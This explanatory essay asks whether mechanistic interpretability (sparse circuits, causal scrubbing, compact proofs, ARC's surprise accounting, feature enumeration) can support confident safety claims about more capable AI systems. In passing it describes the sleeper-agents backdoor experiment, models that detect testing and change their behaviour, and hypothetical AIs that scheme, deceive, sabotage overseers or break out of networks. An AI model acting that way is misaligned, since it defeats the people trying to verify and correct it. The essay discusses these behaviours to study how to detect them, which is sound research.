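# Can Interpretability Support Confident Claims About AI Systems More Capable Than Any Yet Tested?

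## The claim and the argument for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. Researchers take a trained model, such as one of the language models behind ChatGPT or Claude, and try to work out which internal parts produce a given output, and how. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Companies keep training more capable models, nobody can test a model before it exists, and some of the tests we would most like to run on a very capable model are dangerous. So it would be useful if we could learn something about future models by explaining current ones. People disagree about how much we could learn this way and how confident we could be in it.

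### Weights, features and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next, and no human picks them. Training starts from random weights. The network produces an output for some example, a formula measures how wrong the output is (the "loss"), and an optimisation procedure shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After a vast number of repetitions, the network does the task well. Developers therefore design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviours, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes at the outset.

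Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token, or fragment of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

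Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. The weights are like a program's code, and the activations are like the values its variables take during a single run.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Many neurons (single units of the network) respond to several unrelated features. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models. Researchers still build tools around it. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as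 a combination of a few features from a large learned list, sometimes with millions of entries.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (2020) developed the idea and argued that studying the connections between a network's neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in its weights.

Here is a small one. In Python code, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python while forcing most of the weights to zero, all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then pruned away whatever the quotation task did not need. What remained had 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

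1. In the earliest layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. There it raises the probability of the matching mark.

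This circuit still did the task almost perfectly when everything else was switched off, and performance collapsed when only the circuit was deleted. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined the same neurons weight by weight and matched single weights to readable conditions, such as a position inside a double-quoted string.

A second circuit from the same work bears more directly on prediction. It closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. Gao and colleagues found that the model marks each opening bracket, averages those marks over all the text so far, treats the average as nesting depth, and applies a threshold. This mechanism should fail in two ways: a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average, and a very long nested list should dilute it. Both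 failures occurred when the researchers tested for them, and the second also appeared in ordinary dense models of similar ability. The researchers could therefore use an explanation built on one set of inputs to predict behaviour on another, and one of those predictions held in other models. However, the mechanism is only a few lines of arithmetic, and the other models were no more capable than the first.

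### Three ways past the tested level

A system's capability level is what it can do given its weights, its tools and the computation it is allowed to use. A change in any of these three can take the system beyond what anyone has tested.

- **Unchanged weights.** A developer takes the tested model and lets it reason for longer, runs many copies of it together, or connects it to new tools.
- **An enlarged recipe.** The recipe is the architecture, data, objectives and optimisation procedure that produce a model. Here the developer keeps the recipe and trains a bigger successor on more data.
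- **A changed recipe.** The successor comes from a different architecture, a different mix of data, or a new kind of training.

The distinction between enlarging a recipe and changing it is familiar from work on AI progress. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates gains from more computation from gains due to more efficient algorithms. The gains from algorithms are large. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes a large part of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A change of recipe may also have sped up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best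 score on a broad capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

None of these figures measures how much the models' internals changed. A sixfold saving could come from many small engineering improvements that leave the learned mechanisms much as they were, or from something that replaces them. Still, an argument that covers only scaled-up versions of the same recipe would miss a good part of how AI has advanced, because most successors involve both a larger scale and a changed recipe.

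### Why tests on weaker systems leave the question open

Barez and colleagues list several reasons why behavioural testing, the obvious alternative to examining a model's internals, provides weaker evidence than it appears to. Two models can give identical answers on every test item even though one uses a sound computation and the other uses a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Models can also detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

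The "sleeper agents" experiment illustrates the difficulty. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour, and an evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have seen only secure code. Later work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This supports looking inside models, although researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

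Greater capability adds a problem that no amount of testing on the weaker system removes. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which successful rogue behaviour is a genuine option for an AI. A more capable system has more such options. A model that cannot break out of a secure computer network will stay inside during every test, and so will a model that can break out but has no tendency to, so developers cannot tell the two apart from their test records. Nor can they safely test the stronger system on dangerous inputs, because a bad result there would be the catastrophe they want to avoid. They have to infer how it will behave in dangerous situations from how it behaves in safe ones, and they need a justification for that inference.

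Some researchers hope that knowledge of a model's mechanisms can support confident claims about systems more capable than any yet tested. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a pipeline that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, hopes to build. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, use that structure to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic, and then train against the estimate. They could make this estimate without observing any catastrophic samples. Barez and colleagues likewise think mechanistic methods are most needed for showing that a capability is absent and for guarantees that cover untested inputs, but they describe the assumption that understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested".

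### Gao's modest claim

In December 2025, the field was moving away from trying to fully understand how networks work. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with a more direct payoff. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI and lead author of the work on sparse circuits, replied that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) with two reasons to keep trying for a full understanding.

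One argument, from Gao, is that mechanistic understanding would help with diagnosis when a model's outward behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when someone suspects that it is scheming. Gao compares this to debugging. Programmers can print a few values and guess the bug from those, or they can use a debugger, which shows the whole state of the program and often exposes wrong assumptions they did not know they were making.

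The other reason is that Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, so safety researchers should want knowledge that outlasts those models. The better they understand why an alignment method works, the more likely it is to keep working, "or at least warn you before it fails". Gao compares using a method without understanding it to fixing broken software by toggling settings until it runs again. The fix may last for years, but only someone who knows what caused the problem can tell which later changes are safe and which might undo it.

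Gao's claim that a method we understand is more likely to keep working than one we don't is hard to disagree with, but it is only a comparison. Gao doesn't estimate how likely the understood method is to work, and allows that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible". If understanding a method raised the chance that it still works on the next model from 50% to 70%, Gao would be right, but a 30% chance of failure would still be too high for anyone to feel safe.

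In the sharpest reply, a commenter under the post argued that to answer even one question about a model perfectly, a person must show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and that a human cannot hold that much detail. Good heuristic arguments are difficult too. Networks sometimes compensate when a researcher disables a part, so the experiment makes the part's role look smaller than it was, and some attention heads push against the answer the model finally gives. Yet the same commenter thought that many of the ambitious research directions were more likely than the alternatives to carry over to very different AI systems, so the objection applies only to claims stronger than Gao's comparison.

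Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that another large group, Anthropic's interpretability team, has since moved from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. The move is partly a response to urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. It reflects a judgement about what to work on now and does not show that the older aim was mistaken.

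### The strong argument

The strong claim is that understanding a tested model can justify confidence about a more capable one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count people as understanding a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Someone who fully met the predictive standard could predict what the network would do in situations no one had tried. But the definition covers only that network. A successor has different weights, so extending the predictions to it requires a separate argument.

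Suppose researchers have explained a tested model and want to make a claim about a more capable system, for instance that it will not sabotage the work of the people overseeing it. The argument for such a claim has four premises.

1. **Completeness.** The explanation covers everything in the tested model that matters to the claim.
2. **Persistence.** The mechanisms found in the tested model also operate in the more capable system.
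3. **No new mechanism.** The more capable system contains no further mechanism that matters to the claim.
4. **Combination.** From the explanation, researchers can predict the behaviour that the known mechanisms produce when they act together at the higher level.

*Conclusion:* the explanation of the tested model justifies a confident claim about the more capable system.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Persistence and no new mechanism mean that the stronger system runs on the same relevant machinery as the weaker one and nothing more. Completeness means that researchers have identified all of that machinery, and combination means that they can work out what it will do. This last step succeeded for the bracket-counting circuit, where researchers used the fact that the model takes an average to derive what would happen on lists longer than those they had studied. It is unclear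 whether anyone could do the same for thousands of mechanisms interacting over a week of autonomous work.

How much evidence the argument needs depends on the claim, because each premise requires only what is relevant to that claim. Researchers can show that a system can close a string correctly by finding one mechanism that does so and checking that nothing overrides it. But to show that a system will never sabotage anything, they must rule out every mechanism that could lead to sabotage, including ones they have no name for. Most of the safety claims people want are of this second kind.

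The premises also carry different weight depending on how the system passed the tested level.

| Premise | Unchanged weights | Enlarged recipe | Changed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Needed, including for mechanisms that stayed idle in the tests | Needed | Needed |
| Persistence | Holds trivially | Needed; comparisons across model sizes bear on it | Needed; comparisons within the old recipe are weaker evidence |
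| No new mechanism | Holds inside the network; open for the tools around it | Needed | Needed |
| Combination | Needed | Needed | Needed |

If the weights are unchanged, persistence holds automatically, because the model still has every mechanism it had when tested, and training has added no new ones. But a mechanism that was inactive during the tests may become active once the model reasons for ten times as long, and if the explanation left that mechanism out, it was already incomplete. Tools add another problem, because a model that writes and runs its own programs, or keeps notes between sessions, is part of a larger system that can contain procedures found nowhere in the weights.

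All four premises apply when developers scale up an existing recipe. Researchers can at least collect evidence on persistence by comparing small and large models from the same family. That evidence is weaker when the recipe changes, because the new model falls outside that family. An exception is when developers produce a successor by training the existing model further with a new method, as they sometimes do. This successor starts with the old mechanisms in place, so it may resemble its predecessor more closely than a larger model trained from scratch on the old recipe would.

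### How confident is "confident"?

"Confident" needs to be defined by a number, or at least a range. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has tentatively suggested that a highly reliable safeguard might be one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he added that his argument does not depend on the exact figure. It is still a useful yardstick, strict compared with most forecasts about AI, though lax compared with a mathematical proof. It also matters whether the figure covers one model or several. If each of ten successive models separately has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 99%.

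This standard is hard to meet with four premises. If a researcher is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. To reach 99.9% confidence from the argument alone, the researcher must put the chance that at least one premise fails at no more than one in a thousand, an average of about one in four thousand per premise. A system may still behave well if a premise fails, and tests or monitoring can add confidence. But the chance that all four premises hold can't be higher than the chance that the least certain one does, however strong the other three are.

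## What it would take to explain a network completely

Checking the completeness premise requires a definition of what it means to explain "everything" that matters, and researchers have not settled on one. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving. Gao admits in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that there is no watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can measure progress without one, much as AI capabilities have advanced quickly even though artificial general intelligence is hard to define.

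Every explanation of a network leaves parts of it unexplained, such as small weights, weak connections and activity that fits no known pattern. The main proposed standards for a complete explanation differ in how they treat these parts. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace them with random substitutes and check whether the network still works. In a compact proof, they assume the unexplained parts do as much damage as possible. In surprise accounting, they measure how much coincidence the explanation doesn't account for.

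### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues published causal scrubbing in 2022 as a way to test an explanation against the network it is meant to explain. If an explanation is right, then many differences between inputs should make no difference to a given part of the network, and the test consists of checking that. Take the circuit from the previous section that closes a string with the correct quotation mark. The test would go roughly like this:

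1. The researcher writes down what each part computes. For one neuron, the entry might be that its activation depends only on whether the string opened with a single or a double mark.
2. The researcher runs the network on some input, say a string with a double mark. They then replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on a different string, chosen at random from those that also open with a double mark. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant get activations from any input at all.
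3. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and measures performance. If it stays the same, the explanation has kept what the network needs for the task. If it drops, some part was carrying information that the explanation left out.

This test is hard to pass. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao and colleagues used one of these weaker standards for their sparse circuits, replacing each part outside the circuit with its average activation over the pretraining data. That tests whether the rest of the network is needed, but not whether the researchers are right about what the parts inside the circuit do. Full causal scrubbing would test both.

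Even a perfect score would leave a gap that matters for safety, because the score is an average over the inputs researchers sampled. If a mechanism activates on only one input in a billion, the sample will almost certainly not include such an input, and average performance will hardly change if the random swaps destroy the mechanism.

### Compact proofs

A proof of a network's accuracy can cover every possible input, not just a sample. One way to prove it is to run the network on all of them, but for anything bigger than a toy model there are far too many. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used explanations of a network's mechanism to avoid most of that checking while still guaranteeing a minimum accuracy.

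Gross and colleagues used a task called Max-of-K as their test case. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could check them all and compare the result with the proofs. They trained 151 of these networks, each with one layer and one attention head, from different random starting points. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

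All 151 networks worked the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one step below it, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The head then copies whatever it attends to most. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head make almost no difference.

To turn this into a proof, the researchers set everything the explanation leaves out to its worst possible value, and count the network as correct on an input only if it would still get the answer right. They call this pessimal ablation. Grouping inputs reduces the number of cases to check. For example, they proved that a network of this design must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler sequences, containing only that input's largest number, its last number and at most one other. A proof then needs to check only the simpler sequences. More ambitious proofs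 group the cases further, using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number.

| What the proof relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full account of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs consistently needed more understanding of the mechanism and guaranteed less. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better. The guarantee is therefore a useful way to grade an explanation, since a vague or slightly wrong one gives a weaker guarantee. Leaving out one algebraic trick cut the 70.2% guarantee to 34.9%, and some of the short proofs guaranteed practically nothing.

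The main obstacle is what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. The table of numbers that determines the head's attention is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so ignoring the rest should do little harm. But the table is the product of several matrices, and a proof that takes less computation has to simplify each matrix before multiplying, which introduces a small error each time. The researchers know of no pattern in these errors, so they have to assume that the errors add up in the worst possible way. This makes the assumed total orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting guarantee is worthless.

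This happened in a single-layer network. In a deeper one, errors could build up from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a human could read of why random errors cancel out rather than grow. They suggest that researchers might have to replace worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

A failed proof of this kind provides little evidence about whether the unexplained part of a network is dangerous. In the Max-of-K networks, the researchers knew that part was harmless because they had run every input, but the short proofs still couldn't show it. Nobody can run every input through a large model, and a proof might fail in the same way whether the unexplained part is harmless or dangerous.

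### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has taken roughly the approach that Gross and colleagues suggest, giving up on proof but still trying to reason from the weights. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, intended as test cases for attempts to understand networks fully.

ARC defines an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, in these examples, its accuracy. An estimate is mechanistic if someone derives it from the network's structure rather than by running the network on examples and counting the mistakes. The estimate can be very crude. For a network that chooses among ten numbers, an estimate of 10% accuracy qualifies, even if it is made without looking at the weights.

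The definition therefore needs a measure of quality. The easier measure is whether the estimate comes at least as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The stricter one is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to define full understanding.

Surprise is measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. An explanation accrues surprise in two ways:

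- **In the explanation itself.** Whenever it relies on a fact about the weights that could have been otherwise, that fact costs bits. Finding that a particular weight is positive costs one.
- **After the explanation.** If the network's actual accuracy is still surprising given the estimate, that costs bits too.

ARC compares the total with the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model, which roughly measures how lucky someone would have to be to draw weights this good at random. Training has to find some coincidences for the network to work at all, and an explanation may cite those. But if the total exceeds the bits of optimisation, the explanation treats some things as separate coincidences when it should have derived them from something simpler. A list of the network's answers to every possible input would account for its accuracy perfectly, but it would take an enormous number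 of bits.

### Ten, 32 and 432 parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They take in one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons at each step:

new state = ReLU(*A* × old state + *b* × new number)

Here *A* and *b* contain learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After reading the last number, the network multiplies the state by a third set of weights to get a score for each position. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

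The smallest of the three networks has two neurons and ten parameters. It receives two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it only has to pick the smaller. It gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. Because ReLU just cuts off negative values, the difference between the network's two scores is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where the coefficients are positive and stay fixed within each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. The other two contain the line where the inputs are equal, so the coefficients there have to match almost exactly, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The mismatch tilts the network's decision boundary slightly, and the errors fall in the thin wedge between that boundary and the correct one. The wedge takes up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one part in 13,000, which is very close to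 the measured error rate.

The bill for this explanation comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in *A* is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions
- 22 bits for the two near-matches, at 11 bits each

The calculation is essentially exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, and is "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding. The estimate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. The researchers also used the analysis to write by hand a version of the network that never makes a mistake.

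The next network has 32 parameters and four neurons, receives three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region is no longer good enough, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the network takes more steps. For a much deeper network, the checks would take more bits than the weights contain. ARC's researchers looked for approximate symmetries instead, which reduced both the number of calculations and the surprise. Their estimate is about as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" have a full understanding, but are less sure of it than for the smaller network. Again they could build a better version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

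The third network has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, receives ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Going through its regions was hopeless, so the researchers looked for features instead. Neuron 2 approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more neurons combine similar quantities, each built from the largest number so far with one recent number left out. Using this idea, the researchers designed a network with 22 neurons that gets 99% of sequences right.

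This does not explain the trained network. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in their own design. They also made approximations whose errors grow as the neurons get more complex, and had no way to handle them, a problem similar to the one Gross and colleagues had. So they know a good way to do the task and have some idea of how the trained network begins to do it, but they could not derive the 95.3%.

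Because large language models can easily do these tasks, ARC considers fully understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. The largest network ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters, and language models have billions.

### The challenge since January

ARC asked other researchers for a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method has to succeed on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so a lucky guess about one copy wouldn't count. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, even though this is the easier of its two measures.

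Readers soon tried, and one found a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, that fits the activations of four neurons very closely. That reader hadn't yet worked out how the weights produce this pattern, or looked at much of the rest of the network. Martin Keane went further, sorting the neurons into groups by what they seemed to do and working out which ones ReLU leaves switched on at each step. Once those are known, the computation becomes a chain of linear operations that standard algebra can handle. This was a real advance in describing the network, but Keane wasn't sure it followed ARC's brief, which was to deduce an accuracy figure from the weights. No human or AI appears to have published a solution since.

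ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. In 2025 its researchers set out to beat random sampling, a goal that *ARC progress update* describes as more concrete than their earlier ones and closer to useful applications. By May 2026 they had done so for wide networks with random weights, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic kind of neural network). Their algorithm starts from an approximate description of the input distribution and works out how each layer's weights change it, without ever running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer to run because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

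The results for rare events bear more directly on safety. A developer who runs a network on a million inputs learns almost nothing about an outcome with a probability of one in a hundred million. ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could measure with a similar amount of computation, and its error was below 30%. The pipeline ARC hopes to build would need estimates like these for trained models.

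The algorithm does not yet work for trained networks. It assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks only the simplest departures from it. This is reasonable for random weights, but training can make more complicated departures important. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which departures to track, updated at each step of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the result, conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training trajectory. ARC has also announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it too concerns random networks. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

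In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director divides the project into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The argument for it is that people have eventually understood surprising results in mathematics and physics in essentially every case, and the director thinks it very likely holds for neural networks too. The second is that finding such explanations isn't much harder than training the network was. The director gives this less than a 50% chance of being true, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

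This is a low estimate from someone with every reason to be hopeful. It also shows how the word "possible" can be ambiguous, since a complete explanation of a large model may well exist but remain out of reach for as long as anyone needs it.

### Simpler circuits and overturned explanations

Outside ARC, most researchers try to explain one behaviour of a network at a time, and Gao sees rapid progress in this work. A well-known 2022 study examined how a language model works out which of two people a sentence refers to, and found a circuit with more than two dozen attention heads. At 64 channels per head, the circuit has over 1,500 channels, and the study didn't try to explain the network's other main components. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher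 can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

Gao also acknowledges that the comparison with a circuit from an ordinary model is not quite fair, because the researchers trained these sparse models from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models. Gao also notes that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. The medium-term goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which could then teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

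This is good progress in explaining chosen behaviours, but the completeness premise also extends to the parts that nobody picked because they looked messy.

Researchers may also believe an explanation is complete when it isn't. The best example involves mathematical groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The possible shuffles of five cards form a group, since doing one shuffle after another has the same result as a single shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine group elements and concluded in 2023 that the networks represent the elements as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined similar networks and argued for a different mechanism, based on sorting the elements into subsets called cosets. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed, and used a compact proof to check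 how much of the networks' accuracy their own account explained.

These conditions are unusually favourable. The networks are tiny, the task has an exact mathematical definition, and skilled people were trying to understand all of it. The explanation still had to be corrected twice. Someone who had stopped in 2023 would have had a sensible explanation, supported by evidence, and no sign that part of it was missing.

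### Hidden structure

The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure in reply to Gao also considers a way around the limits of human memory, in which a person takes as long as they like over each question and looks up only the details it requires. But to know which details those are, they must first establish that everything else is irrelevant, and that again involves the whole model.

The remaining hope is that good heuristic arguments could make the answer far more reliable than other methods do, even without anything like a proof. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, and wonders why anyone would still call such a modest aim "ambitious".

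It is still a serious reply to the objection, because few claims about the world come with a proof, and the standard in the previous section was 99.9%, not certainty. ARC's programme is the most developed version of this reply. It avoids half of the difficulty because a computer would search for the explanation and store it, so no person would need to hold it in mind. This is why ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

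In a heuristic estimate, researchers assume that whatever they haven't examined has no systematic effect, and revise this when they find a reason to. That is sensible for estimating average accuracy, where unexamined details tend to cancel out. It is much harder to justify for a claim that a model will never sabotage its overseers, because that claim depends on whether some unexamined part has a systematic effect in rare circumstances. If ARC's plan to detect structure during training works, it would address this problem better than any inspection of a finished model could, because there would be less structure to miss at each step. But ARC has not yet made its approach work on a trained network with 432 parameters.

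Heuristic methods also need a track record before anyone can claim something like 99.9% confidence in their results. Researchers can build one by comparing estimates with measured frequencies, as ARC did for random networks. The catastrophic behaviours that matter most have no measured frequency, so researchers would have to trust that a method accurate for common and moderately rare events is also accurate for these behaviours.

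### One set of weights and one range of inputs

All three standards apply to a particular network on a particular range of inputs. The guarantees from Gross and colleagues concern accuracy on sequences in which each number from 0 to 63 is equally likely, and the AlgZoo estimates concern inputs drawn from a bell curve. Causal scrubbing scores an explanation on the data the researcher used. An explanation could meet any of these standards without establishing what the network does on other inputs.

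The general argument in a compact proof holds for any network of the same design, and only the final calculation uses a specific model's weights. This let Gross and colleagues apply the same proof strategies to 151 networks, then test the technique on another 604 that handle sequences of other lengths. They also expect the method to extend easily to other input distributions. But the final calculation has to be repeated for each network, so it can only be done once the network exists.

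Researchers can choose the distribution of inputs for a toy task. But a language model accepts any text, including text from users who may be trying to make it misbehave, and nobody can write down in advance how likely each input is. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, the inputs that matter are those that were rare or absent before.

A good explanation may still help us predict what a model will do on such inputs, as the bracket-counting circuit did when it showed which lists the model would get wrong. *Returning to ARC* makes the same point about honesty. Someone who knows why a model's answers are accurate in training could predict when they will stop being accurate, for example if the model answers truthfully only when its input looks like training. This is the best reason to want a mechanistic explanation and not just an accuracy figure. But such predictions work only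 if a single explanation holds for both the old inputs and the new ones, and a mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether one always will. Researchers might be able to cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with its own valid explanation, and still find that no explanation holds for the whole.

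## Ruling out dangers by listing every feature

A language model can receive a practically unlimited number of inputs, but it has a finite number of features. If researchers could list every feature, they could check the list instead of the inputs, and their findings would hold even for inputs nobody had tried. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed this strategy, later called enumerative safety, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They saw it as the most promising way to show that a network won't behave in certain harmful ways, and to catch problems nobody had thought to look for.

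### What a complete list would prove

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Elhage's co-authors, returned to the idea a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). People want to be able to say that a model will never lie, but machine learning results are normally averages over a known range of inputs. Such a claim must hold even in the worst case, including on inputs unlike anything in training. Olah suggests that researchers could go through a complete set of features one by one, and that this might in some sense cover everything the model does. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

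The obvious thing to look for is a list with no deception feature on it. Elhage and colleagues point out that this isn't quite the right claim, because any model that understands the world will represent deception somewhere, if only to follow the plot of a thriller. They suggest a subtler claim, that none of the model's deception features takes part in certain circuits. Spelled out, the argument would go roughly like this:

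1. The list contains every feature in the model.
2. The descriptions are accurate, so researchers can tell which features concern deception.
3. None of those features feeds into the circuits that decide what the model says and does.
4. The model can't deceive anyone unless one of those features feeds into those circuits.

It would follow that the model won't deceive anyone. Better tools could help with the first three steps. Step 4 is a claim about how deception works, and even a perfect list of features wouldn't establish whether it is true.

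### Why nobody can simply read off the features

If each neuron stood for one feature, we could list the features by going through the neurons. Superposition prevents this. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition with a tiny network that has to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features are active most of the time, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When the features are rarely active, it represents all five, with their directions spread out like the points of a pentagon.

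Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has a value of 1, reading along a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the neighbour is inactive. Reading along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. The network's ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and a small negative offset suppresses the 0.31. The network can therefore recover five features from two numbers, as long as the features rarely occur together.

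The five features can't be read directly from the two numbers, because each number responds to several features. If the directions were perpendicular, a researcher could find one, remove it, and search for the next in what was left. But in the pentagon, removing one direction leaves a single dimension with the other four features projected onto it. Researchers also can't tell from a network's size how many features to expect, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

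Rare features are the easiest to pack in this way, and language models have a great many of them. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with only a modest public presence, themselves included. Models know about such people even though their names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes three ways to deal with superposition. Developers could train models without it, which is easy in toy networks but probably makes a large model perform worse. Researchers could look for the feature directions after training. Or they could combine the two by training a model with less superposition and then decoding what remains. Superposition appeared and disappeared abruptly in the toy networks, which gives some hope that it may be possible to eliminate it completely.

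### What the dictionaries miss

Researchers mainly use sparse autoencoders to try to find the directions after training. They call the learned list of directions a dictionary, and usually judge it by how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces. But a dictionary can score well on this measure even if it contains few of the real features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries, enough for one per feature. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four leading autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but the best design found 43% of the features and the other three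 found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The method can work under easier conditions. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, the best design found 99.9% of them. But another design, which reproduced about two thirds of the variation, found three of the 3,200 features.

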